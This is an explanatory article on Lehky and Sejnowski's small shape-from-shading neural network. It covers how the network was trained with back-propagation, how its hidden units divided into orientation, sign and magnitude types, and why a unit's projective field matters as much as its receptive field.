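# The shape-from-shading network of Lehky and Sejnowski, and the idea of a unit's projective field

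## Edge detectors, shading and small trained networks

The shape-from-shading network is a small artificial neural network that Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski built at Johns Hopkins University in 1987. It takes a small patch of a shaded image and estimates how the surface in that patch curves. Computer-vision researchers call the general problem of recovering three-dimensional form from gradations of light and dark "shape from shading". The network is remembered more for the term *projective field*, which Lehky and Sejnowski introduced while explaining how its parts worked, than for its answers to that problem. A unit's projective field is the pattern of effects it has on later stages of processing, while the older term *receptive field* refers to the pattern of input that drives the unit. Neuroscientists had long inferred a neuron's function from its receptive field, and Lehky and Sejnowski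 used their network to argue that this inference is unreliable without the projective field as well.

### Receptive fields and the edge-detector reading

The receptive field of a cell in the visual system is the region of the retina, or of the visual scene, where light can change the cell's firing. A map of the field also shows where light raises the firing and where it lowers it. Stephen Kuffler found round fields in the cat's retina in 1953. Some cells fire more when light falls on a small central disc and less when it falls on the surrounding ring, and others do the reverse. Cells in the lateral geniculate body, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex, have the same two arrangements.

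David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, physiologists at Harvard Medical School, used a fine tungsten electrode to record from single cells in the visual cortex of forty anaesthetised cats. They moved patterns of white light about a screen in front of each cat to find out what made each cell fire. In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962), they sorted 303 cells into two groups.

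They called 233 of the cells *simple*. A simple cell's field consists of excitatory and inhibitory strips side by side, with straight boundaries. The effects of light on different parts of the same strip add up, and the effects of light on neighbouring strips cancel, so you can roughly predict how the cell will respond to any shape from a map made with small spots. Many of these cells had a narrow strip with a flank of the opposite sign on either side. The best stationary stimulus for a cell with an excitatory strip was a slit of light that just covered the strip, and turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually reduced the response sharply or abolished it. Diffuse light over the whole field had almost no effect.

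The other 70 cells were *complex*. Small-spot maps did not predict their behaviour and often could not be made at all. One cell did not respond to round spots of any size, but a thin horizontal slit affected its firing anywhere within a field three degrees across. The cell fired when the slit came on in the lower half of the field and when it went off in the upper half. The slit had to be horizontal, but its exact position within each half mattered little.

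In 1965 Hubel and Wiesel described another type of cell in two visual areas beyond the primary one. They called these cells hypercomplex, and physiologists now call them *end-stopped*. The cells respond to a line of the right orientation, but the response weakens if the line extends past a certain length. Because an end-stopped cell responds to a line that stops within its field, it could signal a corner or a tight bend in an outline.

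If a cell's function is to signal whatever stimulus makes it fire most, these findings suggest that the cells are *detectors*, each signalling an edge or bar of a given orientation at a given place, and that the visual cortex begins by finding the outlines of objects. The recordings alone do not establish this. Hubel and Wiesel used "edge" as the name of a stimulus in which two areas of different brightness meet at a line. They assigned only 17 simple cells and 14 complex cells to the categories that responded best to edges, although they left 117 simple cells unsorted because they had studied these mainly with moving stimuli. Most of the cells they did sort responded best to slits and dark bars.

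Sejnowski and Lehky (1987), in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, gave a reason to doubt that assumption. Object boundaries take up little of any image, yet most cells in the visual cortex respond best to oriented bars and edges. The same cells also respond, more weakly, to texture and to gradual changes in light. Suppose a simple cell's response is the light on its excitatory strip minus the light on its inhibitory strip. A sharp edge that puts 9 units of light on the excitatory strip and 1 on the inhibitory strip gives a response of 8. A gentle gradient that puts 6 on one and 4 on the other gives 2, and even light, with 5 on each, gives 0. If the cell is an edge detector, the response of 2 is a weak false alarm. But it could equally be a measurement of the gradient, and gradients cover far more of a typical image than edges do.

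### What shading tells about a surface

Computer vision had also neglected shading. Ikeuchi and Horn (1981) complained in *Numerical Shape from Shading and Occluding Boundaries* that much work in the field used brightness only to divide an image into regions and ignored what it reveals about the slope of a surface. A matte, or Lambertian, surface scatters light so evenly that it looks equally bright from every direction, and its brightness depends only on the angle at which the light strikes it. If a patch facing the light directly has brightness 1, a patch turned 60 degrees away has brightness 0.5, the cosine of 60 degrees.

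Take a surface seen from straight ahead, and let $p$ and $q$ be its slopes in the horizontal and vertical directions of the image. If the light comes from the direction $(l_x, l_y, l_z)$, a set of three numbers giving its sideways, upward and frontal parts, then the brightness of a matte patch is

$$E = \frac{l_z - p\,l_x - q\,l_y}{\sqrt{1 + p^2 + q^2}}.$$

Each point of the image supplies one number, $E$, but the orientation of the surface there takes two, $p$ and $q$. A brightness of 0.5, for example, fits a surface facing in any direction 60 degrees from the light, and these directions form a cone. To resolve the ambiguity, Ikeuchi and Horn assumed that the surface is smooth and started from the places where it curves out of sight, since the outline gives the orientation there. They then repeatedly adjusted the orientations at all points together until the estimates agreed with the image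 and with one another. Another method is to photograph the object again from the same position under a different lamp, which supplies a second equation for each point. Sejnowski and Lehky thought that the analytical approach relied on assumptions that do not suit a nervous system. They asked instead whether a small patch of shading, with no information about the lamp, is enough to recover the *curvature* of the surface.

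Curvature measures how quickly a surface bends, and for a circular arc it is 1 divided by the radius. On most surfaces it depends on the direction of measurement. The back of a spoon, for example, might bend across its width like a circle of radius 2 cm and along its length like a circle of radius 5 cm, giving curvatures of 0.5 and 0.2 per centimetre. These largest and smallest values are the *principal curvatures*, and their directions always meet at a right angle. In every other direction the value lies in between (at 45 degrees on this spoon it is 0.35). A ball has two equal principal curvatures, and on a drinks can the smaller one is zero. The two values do not depend on the choice of coordinates, which makes them a good description of shape. In the convention that Sejnowski and Lehky used, convex surfaces have positive curvature and concave ones negative, so the bowl of the same spoon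 has curvatures of −0.5 and −0.2.

Shading alone does not determine the sign of the curvature. Suppose a shallow bump is lit by a lamp off to the right, 45 degrees from the line of sight. A point on the right flank that faces 20 degrees to the right is 25 degrees from the light and has brightness 0.91. The matching point on the left flank is 65 degrees from the light and has brightness 0.42. If a dent of the same shape replaces the bump and the lamp moves to the same angle on the left, the image is identical. The right-hand wall of the dent faces left, so it is 25 degrees from the light and has brightness 0.91, and the left-hand wall has brightness 0.42. The same happens at other angles, because turning a bump into a dent reverses the signs of $p$ and $q$ in the formula, moving the lamp to the opposite side reverses $l_x$ and $l_y$, and the two changes cancel at every point.

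No method, in a brain or a computer, can resolve this ambiguity from one shaded patch without information from outside the patch. Sejnowski and Lehky made two assumptions about their images. The light always came from above, so a patch with its bright side at the top had to be convex, and both principal curvatures always had the same sign, which excludes saddles. They noted some evidence that people also interpret shading as though the light were overhead.

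### Units, weights and back-propagation

A *unit* in an artificial neural network is a simple computing element, a rough stand-in for a neuron. It receives numbers from other units, multiplies each by the strength, or *weight*, of its connection, and adds the results. It then uses an S-shaped curve to convert the total into its activity, a number between 0 and 1. Positive weights are excitatory and negative weights are inhibitory. If two input units have activities of 0.8 and 0.5, and their weights onto a third unit are +2 and −1, the total is 1.1 and the third unit's activity is about 0.75 on the usual S-shaped curve. Each unit also has an adjustable threshold that shifts the curve left or right.

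Lehky and Sejnowski's network had three layers of such units. Activity in the input layer represents the image, and activity in the output layer represents the curvatures and their directions. The *hidden units* in the layer between them have no role assigned in advance. In this network, a hidden unit's receptive field is the pattern of its incoming weights, and its projective field is the pattern of its outgoing weights.

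Sejnowski and Lehky had used intuition and what physiologists knew to work out the wiring of their earlier model of binocular rivalry, the alternation people experience when their two eyes receive images that do not match. They did not trust intuition to produce a plausible circuit for the deeper stages of vision, so they set the weights with *back-propagation*, a training method that David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams had described in 1986.

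Training starts with small random weights, which have to differ so that hidden units can specialise on different parts of the problem. The program presents an example with a known answer, computes the activities layer by layer, and compares the output with that answer. It then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats these steps thousands of times, moving to the next example each time.

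This calculation is easy for weights that end on an output unit, because that unit's error can be measured directly. A hidden unit has no correct answer to be compared with, so back-propagation works out its error by sending the output errors backwards along its outgoing connections, multiplying each by the weight it passes through. Suppose a hidden unit has a weight of +3 onto an output unit whose activity is 0.2 too low, and a weight of −1 onto another whose activity is 0.1 too high. Leaving aside a factor for the steepness of the S-curve, its error signal is 3 × 0.2 + (−1) × (−0.1) = 0.7, which means it should be more active. The program then adjusts the unit's incoming weights to make it more active on similar images. So the receptive field a hidden unit develops during training depends on where its output goes.

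The method appealed to Sejnowski and Lehky because the modeller specifies only the task, by giving examples of inputs and desired outputs. Training then determines what the hidden units respond to, without relying on the modeller's guess about how a cortical cell should respond.

### How the projective field got its name

Sejnowski and Lehky suggested the new term in 1987, near the end of a chapter for a Society for Neuroscience short course on computational neuroscience held that year. They wrote that the pattern of a unit's outputs "might be called the 'projective field'", in analogy with the receptive field. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), *Network model of shape-from-shading*, a three-page report published in *Nature* on 2 June, adopted the term for the connections that a neuron makes with other neurons at later stages of processing, and included it in the subtitle. A full account followed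 in 1990 in the *Proceedings of the Royal Society*.

Strictly, a unit's outgoing connections are different from its effects on other units. In a three-layer network the difference hardly matters, because a hidden unit can influence the output only through its outgoing weights. In a brain, where signals pass through many stages and loop back, a neuron may strongly affect cells to which it has no direct connection.

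The phrase "projective field" seems to have been new. Searches of PubMed and the web found no earlier use, although this is weak evidence because much of the literature from that period survives only on paper. There was a precedent for describing a neuron by what it acts on. By 1978, physiologists who studied movement were writing about the "muscle field" of a cell in the motor cortex, the group of muscles that its firing affects. Motor cells are close to the muscles, so it was natural to describe them by their outputs. For cells in the visual cortex, which are several stages away from any muscle, the receptive field was what physiologists could measure with an electrode and a screen.

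Lehky and Sejnowski kept sharp boundaries out of their training images, so that shading was the only cue to curvature. With no edges to detect, what would the hidden units learn to respond to? Could a physiologist have worked out their function by probing them with slits of light, as Hubel and Wiesel had probed cells in the cat's visual cortex?

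## How the shape-from-shading network was built and trained

### The training images

Lehky and Sejnowski generated their training images by computer, and every image showed the same kind of surface, an elliptic paraboloid. This is a smooth bump, or a smooth bowl, with an elliptical cross-section. If $u$ and $v$ are distances from the centre of the surface along its two axes, its height towards the viewer is

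$$z = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\kappa_1 u^2 + \kappa_2 v^2\right),$$

where $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are the principal curvatures at the centre. Two positive values give a bump and two negative values give a bowl.

The training set contained 2,000 images, each defined by seven numbers: the two principal curvatures, the orientation of the surface, the horizontal and vertical position of its centre, and two angles for the direction of the light. The network had to output only the first three. The other four varied from image to image, so the network had to give the same answer for the same surface, regardless of its position in the window or the direction of the light, to do well.

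Lengths in the images are in degrees of visual angle, the angle that something takes up at the eye. A thumb held at arm's length is about two degrees wide. Curvature is therefore measured per degree. A curvature of 10.8 per degree is that of a circle with a radius of 1/10.8, or about 0.09 degrees, so these surfaces are small and sharply bent.

Using a paraboloid removed one source of edges. Seen along its axis, a paraboloid keeps getting steeper away from the centre but never turns away from the viewer, so it has no rim where the surface curves out of sight, as a ball does.

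Shadows could also have introduced edges. In 1987 Sejnowski and Lehky described the surfaces only as Lambertian, so that brightness is $\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the light and the direction the surface faces. Under a single distant lamp, brightness reaches zero at 90 degrees and stays there, which leaves a visible boundary where the shaded side begins. On a surface with a curvature of 10.8 per degree, a lamp 45 degrees to one side would put that boundary only 0.09 degrees from the centre. In their full account of 1990, they explained that some of the light was diffuse, coming from a spread of directions, and that this prevented shadow edges. In the extreme case, a matte surface lit by an entire hemisphere of sky has brightness $(1 + \cos\theta)/2$, which is still 0.5 at 90 degrees and fades smoothly to zero at 180.

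### What the two assumptions are worth

The earlier example of the bump and the dent involved two surfaces that produce the same image under opposite lamps. For a paraboloid there are in fact four such surfaces. Put the axes of the surface along $x$ and $y$, so that its slopes are $p = -\kappa_1 x$ and $q = -\kappa_2 y$, and the brightness formula for a single lamp becomes

$$E = \frac{l_z + \kappa_1 l_x\, x + \kappa_2 l_y\, y}{\sqrt{1 + \kappa_1^2 x^2 + \kappa_2^2 y^2}}.$$

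The bottom line contains only squares of the curvatures, and the top line multiplies each curvature by the part of the light along the same axis. You can therefore reverse the signs of $\kappa_1$ and $l_x$ together without changing the image, and likewise those of $\kappa_2$ and $l_y$. Reversing one pair turns a bump into a saddle, and reversing both turns it into a bowl.

Suppose a bump has its axes at 30 and 120 degrees, measured anticlockwise from the horizontal, and a lamp lights it from straight above, at 90 degrees. A bowl with the lamp at 270 degrees gives the same image, and so do two saddles, one with the lamp at 150 degrees and the other at 330. Assuming that light comes from above rules out the lamps at 270 and 330 degrees, which leaves the bump and one saddle. Assuming that both curvatures have the same sign then rules out the saddle. Each assumption only halves the number of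 candidates, so if either were missing, identical inputs could require different outputs, and training could not fix this.

Sejnowski and Lehky considered the second assumption, the same-sign rule, easier to give up than the first. Their network received one small patch in isolation, which they compared to looking at the world through a long narrow tube. They thought the rule might become unnecessary if the network had to describe a larger and more complicated surface consistently. They also thought that an array of such networks, which they did not build, could exchange information and use the wider scene to resolve what a single patch leaves ambiguous.

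### The input layer

The input layer had 122 units in two superimposed hexagonal arrays of 61. One array contained ON units, which respond to bright spots, and the other contained OFF units, which respond to dark ones, so one unit of each kind sampled every point on the grid. Their receptive fields were modelled on the two types of round, centre-surround field in the retina and the lateral geniculate body. Neighbouring fields overlapped extensively.

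The field has the shape of the Laplacian of a Gaussian. A Gaussian is a bell-shaped hill, and the Laplacian adds up its second derivatives, the rates at which its slope changes, in the horizontal and vertical directions. Apart from a constant factor, the weight that an ON unit gives to light at a distance $r$ from the middle of its field is

$$\left(1 - \frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2},$$

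where $\sigma$ sets the size of the field. The weight is 1 in the middle, zero at $r = 1.41\sigma$, and about −0.14 at $r = 2\sigma$. OFF units have the same weights with the signs reversed. Each unit's response to an image is the brightness at every point multiplied by the weight there and added up.

Even light produces no response because the positive and negative weights cancel exactly. A steady gradient produces none either, since the extra light on one side of the field makes up for the missing light on the other. The unit responds only to a change in the gradient. Sejnowski and Lehky gave this as a computational reason for choosing such inputs, besides their likeness to biology, because it tends to compensate for the way an object's appearance changes with the direction of the light.

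The brightness formula shows how this works, and how far. Close to the centre of the paraboloid it is approximately

$$E \approx l_z + \kappa_1 l_x\, x + \kappa_2 l_y\, y - \tfrac{1}{2}\, l_z\left(\kappa_1^2 x^2 + \kappa_2^2 y^2\right).$$

The first term is even light and the next two are a steady gradient, so a small ON unit at the centre does not respond to any of the three. Its response is proportional to $l_z(\kappa_1^2 + \kappa_2^2)$, which does not include the sideways parts of the light, $l_x$ and $l_y$, so moving the lamp from one side to the other does not change it. The unit compensates only partly for the lamp's direction, though, because moving the lamp from the line of sight to 45 degrees away reduces $l_z$ from 1 to 0.71 and weakens the response by 29 per cent.

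The same expression contains the squares of the curvatures, so the unit at the centre responds equally to a bump and to a bowl. The smaller terms that this approximation leaves out differ between the two. When the light comes from above, they make ON units just above the centre of a bump respond more strongly than those just below it, and do the reverse for a bowl. Later units therefore have to compare activity across the array to recover the sign of the curvature, without being given the position of the centre.

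### The output layer and its code

Lehky and Sejnowski used 24 output units, arranged in four rows and six columns, each broadly tuned to certain surfaces. The simplest output layer would have had three units, one for each of the two principal curvatures and one for the orientation angle. The columns have preferred orientations 30 degrees apart, which covers the full range because an axis at 180 degrees is the same as an axis at 0. The first two rows represent the smaller principal curvature, one for convex surfaces and one for concave surfaces, and the other two rows do the same for the larger curvature. Units in the convex rows prefer a curvature of +8 per degree, and units in the concave rows prefer −8.

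Each unit's ideal activity falls off gradually as the surface departs from its preferred orientation and curvature. This gradual tuning was meant to resemble the visual cortex, where a cell's response typically depends on several properties at once, although nobody had yet demonstrated cells that respond specifically to curvature. It also makes a single unit's activity ambiguous, because infinitely many combinations of curvature and orientation produce the same level. The network resolves this with a *distributed code*, in which the joint activity of several broadly tuned units specifies a value that no single unit can. Sejnowski and Lehky compared this to colour vision, where the response of one type of receptor is ambiguous but the relative responses of three types distinguish a very large number of colours.

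The tuning formula has a part for curvature, a part for orientation and a factor for *eccentricity*, which expresses how far the surface departs from being round. Eccentricity matters because a surface with two equal curvatures has no long axis, and any orientation signal for it would be arbitrary. The curvature part works on a logarithmic scale, so that halving the preferred curvature has the same effect as doubling it. One bell curve with this property is

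$$M(c) = e^{-\left(\log_2 (c/8)\right)^2},$$

which is 1 at a curvature of 8 and 0.37 at both 4 and 16.

Lehky and Sejnowski give the example of a convex surface with principal curvatures of 4.2 and 10.8 per degree and its long axis at 37.8 degrees. Among the units that prefer 30 degrees, the nearest preferred orientation, the ideal activity is about 0.39 for the convex unit in the smaller-curvature row and about 0.77 for the convex unit in the larger-curvature row. The second value is higher because 10.8 is closer than 4.2 to the preferred curvature of 8 per degree on a logarithmic scale. The larger curvature, 10.8, is 1.35 times the preferred value, while 4.2 is little more than half of it. The bell curve above gives $M(4.2) = 0.42$ and $M(10.8) = 0.83$. If the orientation and eccentricity terms together multiply both by about 0.93, the results are 0.39 and 0.77.

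The other columns provide the information missing from these two units. The surface's axis is 7.8 degrees from the orientation preferred by the 30-degree column, 22.2 from that of the 60-degree column and 37.8 from that of the 0-degree column. The concave rows are inactive, and activity in the remaining rows is highest in the 30-degree column, lower in the 60-degree column and lower still in the 0-degree column. This pattern shows that the axis lies between 30 and 60 degrees, nearer to 30.

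Curvature has no such overlapping preferences. For convex surfaces, each pair of rows has a single preferred value, 8, so two curvatures that are the same factor below and above 8 give the same magnitude response. For example, 4.2 gives the same response as $8^2/4.2$, or about 15.2, and 10.8 gives the same response as about 5.9.

Knowing which row is which removes some of the ambiguity in the example. The smaller curvature must be 4.2, because the alternative, 15.2, exceeds both candidates for the larger curvature, 5.9 and 10.8. But the magnitude responses still fit a surface with curvatures of 4.2 and 5.9 as well as they fit the real one, whose curvatures are 4.2 and 10.8.

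Sejnowski and Lehky acknowledged that their output layer represented curvature poorly and suggested two remedies. One was to add output units with overlapping curvature preferences. If a second convex unit preferred 16 per degree and had the same bell curve, its response would be about 0.02 to a curvature of 4.2 and nearly 1 to a curvature of 15.2, so the pair of units would easily distinguish the two curvatures. The other was to sample the image with centre-surround fields of several sizes. Both would have taken a great deal of computing time, and they tried neither. The published network can therefore represent the direction of a surface's axes better than how much the surface curves, whatever its hidden units learn.

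### The learning rule

The network had 27 hidden units between these two layers, though about 20 gave the same performance. Each hidden unit had 122 incoming and 24 outgoing weights, for a total of 3,942 across the network. The program treated the threshold of each hidden and output unit as one more weight, from a special unit whose activity was always 1.

To write back-propagation in symbols, let $s_j$ be the activity of unit $j$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$. For an output unit with ideal activity $s_i^*$, the error signal is

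$$\delta_i = (s_i^* - s_i)\, s_i (1 - s_i).$$

The factor $s_i(1 - s_i)$ is the steepness of the usual S-curve at that activity. It is greatest at 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as the unit approaches 0 or 1. The error signal of a hidden unit $j$ is

$$\delta_j = s_j (1 - s_j) \sum_i w_{ij}\, \delta_i.$$

The product $\delta_i s_j$ then shows how far, and in which direction, the weight $w_{ij}$ should move for the current image. A step that suits one image may harm others, so the program keeps a running average $g_{ij}$ of these products and changes the weight by a multiple of the average:

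$$g_{ij} \leftarrow \alpha\, g_{ij} + (1 - \alpha)\, \delta_i s_j, \qquad w_{ij} \leftarrow w_{ij} + \varepsilon\, g_{ij}.$$

The smoothing constant $\alpha$ sets how long past images continue to affect the weight changes, and the learning rate $\varepsilon$ sets the step size. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had written the rule with the learning rate in place of $(1 - \alpha)$. Sejnowski and Lehky's version let them adjust the smoothing without changing the step size. If an output's actual and ideal activities differ by less than a third constant, the margin, the program sends back no error, so that output causes no learning.

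The 1987 chapter and the 1990 account list different typical values:

| Constant | 1987 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, $\alpha$ | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Learning rate, $\varepsilon$ | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Margin | 0.1 | 0.03 |

If the output unit from the example, whose ideal activity is 0.77, has an activity of 0.60 early in training, its error is 0.17, which is outside either margin. Multiplying the error by the steepness, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, gives an error signal of about 0.041. For the weight from a hidden unit with activity 0.5, the product of the error signal and the hidden unit's activity is about 0.020. With the 1990 constants, 5 per cent of that product enters the running average at once, and multiplying this by 10 raises the weight by about 0.01. The effect of this image continues through later updates, each time at 95 per cent of its previous size, and adds up to about 0.2. With the 1987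 constants, the immediate change would be 0.002 and the total 0.02.

The margin determines when the program stops adjusting the weights. In 1990 the output unit was close enough to its target anywhere between 0.74 and 0.80, and in 1987 anywhere between 0.67 and 0.87. The margin is especially useful for units that should be silent, such as the concave rows when the surface is convex. The S-curve approaches 0 but never reaches it, so without a margin the program would keep enlarging the weights on images that the network already gets right.

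In the 1987 run, the program made 20 passes through the whole set of images, about 40,000 presentations in all. By then the average correlation between the network's outputs and the correct ones was 0.9.

### What the designers fixed and what training supplied

Lehky and Sejnowski chose the surfaces and their lighting, how the input units sampled the image, how the output units represented the answer, and the number of hidden units. Training determined the weights and thresholds, and therefore the receptive fields of the hidden units.

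The input and output codes still restrict what training can produce. A hidden unit can only combine centre-surround inputs, and its error signal comes entirely from output units that prefer particular orientations. In *Computational Neuroscience*, a review published three months after the *Nature* report, Sejnowski, Koch and Churchland (1988) listed among the main findings about layered networks that performance depends critically on how the input units represent incoming information. Lehky and Sejnowski described the resemblance between their hidden units and cells in the visual cortex as surprising. It is less surprising given that the output layer already contained a bank of orientation-tuned units, a feature borrowed from the cortex. Training on the same images with a different output code, such as one unit for each of the three numbers, would show how much the resemblance depends on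 the output code.

The designers also left to training some properties that a modeller could build in. A bump on the left of the window and the same bump on the right activate different input units, and the weights from one set have no built-in relation to the weights from the other. The network has to learn from examples that position does not matter, and that rotating the image should rotate the estimated direction. It also has to learn to discount the lighting, with only partial help from the input units. *Curvature Fields from Shading Fields* (2023) presents a neural model for the same kind of matte surface whose structure makes the output shift and rotate with the image. That model also incorporates mathematical constraints on shape that hold under any lighting. It estimates a single number describing curvature in each receptive field, whereas Lehky and Sejnowski trained their network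 to estimate two curvatures and a direction.

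## What the hidden units learned: incoming and outgoing connections

Lehky and Sejnowski published the trained weights of all 27 hidden units in a single diagram. Each unit appears as a small grey figure, with its incoming weights at the bottom and its outgoing weights at the top, so a reader can compare the unit's receptive field with its projective field.

### How to read the weight diagram

Each weight appears as a square, white if excitatory and black if inhibitory. The area of the square is proportional to the strength of the weight, so a weight four times as strong has a square twice as wide.

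The lower part of each figure has two hexagons of 61 positions, laid out like the points where the input units sample the image. The bottom hexagon shows the weights from the ON units, and the one above it shows the weights from the OFF units. The weights onto the output units are at the top, in the same four rows and six columns as the output layer. From top to bottom, the rows are smaller convex, smaller concave, larger convex and larger concave, and each column has its own preferred orientation.

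A separate square in the upper left corner shows the unit's bias, which is its threshold with the sign reversed. With no input, a unit with a bias of +1 has an activity of 0.73, and one with a bias of −1 has an activity of 0.27.

The two hexagons have to be read together. The input units do not respond to even light, so a white square in the ON hexagon means that the hidden unit becomes more active when a spot at that position is brighter than its surroundings. A black square at the same position in the OFF hexagon also means that the unit favours light over dark there, because a dark spot would activate the OFF unit and so inhibit the hidden unit. Sejnowski and colleagues reported that these patterns accurately predict how a unit responds to simulated patterns of light, which justifies treating the hexagons as a map of the receptive field.

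### The incoming weights

Most hidden units had oriented receptive fields, with excitatory and inhibitory regions side by side, like those of simple cells. A few had round fields, and some fields were irregular.

The oriented patterns resemble a wiring scheme that Hubel and Wiesel proposed in 1962 to explain simple cells. They suggested that a simple cell receives excitation from a row of geniculate cells whose round fields lie along a line, and that it fires only when many of them are active together. It therefore responds to a slit of light along the line but not to one across it, which activates only one or two of the geniculate cells. A hidden unit with a white band across its ON hexagon has the same arrangement of excitatory inputs.

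The rest of the circuit resembles the cortex less closely. Sejnowski and colleagues pointed out that drugs that block inhibition within the cortex partly abolish the orientation preference of some cells, and that physiologists had still not settled how the preference arises 25 years after they first asked. The hidden units, by contrast, have no connections with one another, so their orientation preference comes entirely from their incoming weights. Lehky and Sejnowski used back-propagation only to construct the network, not to explain how such cells develop.

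Some hidden units developed no clear pattern of connections. Sejnowski and Lehky called this "cell death" and found that removing these units did not change the network's performance. The learning rule suggests why this happens. A hidden unit's error signal reaches it through its outgoing weights, so while those are close to zero, its incoming weights hardly change. Units that happen to start with more useful weights improve sooner and reduce the output errors, leaving little for the slower units to correct.

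### Three kinds of outgoing pattern

Based on their incoming weights alone, the hidden units would seem to form two groups, oriented and round. The oriented units can be divided again by whether the outgoing weights in the block differ mainly from column to column or from row to row.

The unit at the bottom left of the 1987 diagram is an *orientation unit*, or type 1. Its outgoing weights vary strongly between columns and little between rows, so when it is active it favours some orientations over others, for both convex and concave surfaces and for both principal curvatures. It therefore provides information about the direction of the surface's axes and almost none about how much the surface curves.

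The unit at the bottom right also has outgoing weights onto all the columns, but they vary mainly between rows. It strongly inhibits the output units for convex surfaces, whatever their preferred orientation. When it is active, the output layer can hardly represent a bump, so the unit must be active mainly for bowls if the network is to answer correctly. This is a *sign unit*, or type 2. Many sign units have oriented receptive fields, and a physiologist who mapped one with small spots of light would probably classify it as a detector of bars or edges at a particular angle, even though it has little effect on which orientation the output layer represents.

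The unit at the top left is a *magnitude unit* (type 3) with a round receptive field. Its outgoing weights differ between the rows for the larger curvature and the rows for the smaller one, so it signals the relative size of the two principal curvatures. The output layer needs this signal because orientation units and sign units affect both sets of rows in much the same way. Without magnitude units, those rows would have nearly equal activity even for a surface shaped like a long ridge.

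Each output depends on more than one hidden unit. Suppose one unit of each type is fully active, the output units have thresholds of zero, and the weights have the round values below. The table covers the output units that prefer 30 and 120 degrees.

| Output unit | From orientation unit | From sign unit | From magnitude unit | Total | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, convex, 30° | +1 | −4 | −1 | −4 | 0.02 |
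| Smaller, convex, 120° | −1 | −4 | −1 | −6 | 0.00 |
| Smaller, concave, 30° | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Smaller, concave, 120° | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Larger, convex, 30° | +1 | −4 | +1 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Larger, convex, 120° | −1 | −4 | +1 | −4 | 0.02 |
| Larger, concave, 30° | +1 | 0 | +1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Larger, concave, 120° | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0.50 |

The result represents a bowl whose axis is closer to 30 degrees than to 120 and whose larger curvature is nearer to the preferred value of 8 per degree than its smaller curvature is. If the sign unit is inactive, the convex rows become as active as the concave rows, and the output no longer distinguishes a bump from a bowl. Representing a bump requires another sign unit that inhibits the concave rows. More orientation units are also needed, because this one does not distinguish 75 degrees from 165, which both lie halfway between 30 and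 120, on opposite sides.

### Why a round field cannot signal everything

The geometry of the images explains part of this division of labour. If a bump and a bowl have the same axes and the same amount of curvature, are both centred in the window, and are lit from the same direction, the image of the bowl is the image of the bump rotated by 180 degrees. This is because the slope of the bowl at any point equals the slope of the bump at the point directly opposite across the centre.

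A hidden unit whose receptive field looks the same after a half-turn must respond equally to the images of a bump and its matching bowl, so it cannot signal the sign of the curvature. A field with a central excitatory band and equal inhibitory flanks, centred in the window, has this symmetry, but a field with excitation on one side and inhibition on the other does not. If the surfaces lie off-centre, the bump that matches a given bowl lies on the opposite side of the window. A symmetric unit still gives the same range of responses to bumps as to bowls, provided that the centres are spread evenly around the window.

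A round field in the middle of the window looks the same however it is rotated, so it cannot signal orientation either. Of the three properties, only the size of the curvatures remains, so the receptive field alone rules out two of the possible roles for the magnitude units. It rules out much less for the oriented units, because a lopsided oriented field responds to both the sign and the orientation of a surface. The outgoing weights determine which of the two affects the output.

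### Sorting the units by hand

Lehky and Sejnowski sorted the units into types by looking at the patterns. Their first published description, in 1987, gave two broad classes, one for the direction of the largest curvature and one for the magnitudes of the curvatures, along with a few circular units. However, their example of the second class was the unit that inhibits the convex rows, which signals the sign of the curvature. The numbered types appeared in 1988, when Sejnowski and colleagues printed one example of each.

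The units could be sorted by numerical scores instead of by eye. A unit's sign score would be its average weight onto the convex rows minus its average weight onto the concave rows. Its magnitude score would be the average onto the rows for the larger curvature minus the average onto the rows for the smaller one, and its orientation score would be the highest column average minus the lowest. In the table above, the sign unit scores −4 for sign and 0 for the other two. A unit that scored 2 for both sign and orientation would not clearly belong to either type, and sorting by eye can hide how many such units there are. Sejnowski and Lehky reported that the units tended to discriminate orientation or curvature but not both. They also warned that combinations of units might provide information not apparent from any single unit.

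Another way to look for such combinations is cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups similar patterns. In *Neural Representation and Neural Computation*, Churchland and Sejnowski (1990) described its use on NETtalk, a network with 80 hidden units that converts written English into speech sounds. The researchers calculated each hidden unit's average activity for each of 79 letter-sound pairings, then grouped the pairings that produced similar patterns. Vowels and consonants fell into separate groups in every network they analysed, although the individual units differed greatly from one network to the next.

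Sejnowski and Lehky trained the shape-from-shading network many times from different random weights, and the same three types of hidden unit always appeared. The details of the receptive fields and the number of dead units varied, and a unit could have the reverse of its counterpart's weights in another run. The three types are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one set of starting weights. But the same people sorted the units by eye each time, so the repeated runs don't show how sharply the types are separated.

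### How accurate the network was

After about 40,000 presentations, the median correlation between the network's outputs and the correct ones was about 0.88. It was 0.91 on training images and 0.88 on new ones, a small gap that indicates the network had not simply memorised its examples. Its capacity to do so was also limited, because it had only about 4,000 adjustable weights to fit 48,000 target values, 24 for each of the 2,000 images.

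A correlation of 0.88 is weak evidence that the network recovered the size of the curvatures accurately, because correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. If every output had exactly half its correct activity, the correlation would still be 1, even though the output layer represents the size of a curvature partly by how active its units are.

The surface from the earlier example, with curvatures of 4.2 and 10.8 per degree and its axis at 37.8 degrees, gives some idea of what the score rewards. Assume that the orientation part of the ideal tuning is

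$$\frac{1 + \cos 2\Delta}{2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the angle between the surface's axis and the orientation the output unit prefers. Suppose a network gets only the sign right, so that all 12 convex output units have the same activity and the concave ones are silent. Its correlation with the correct pattern is about 0.66. If it also gets the orientation right but gives the rows for the smaller and the larger curvature identical activity, the correlation is about 0.93. These figures are for a single surface and would differ for others, but they show that a network could reach 0.88 on many images while learning very little about the relative size of the curvatures.

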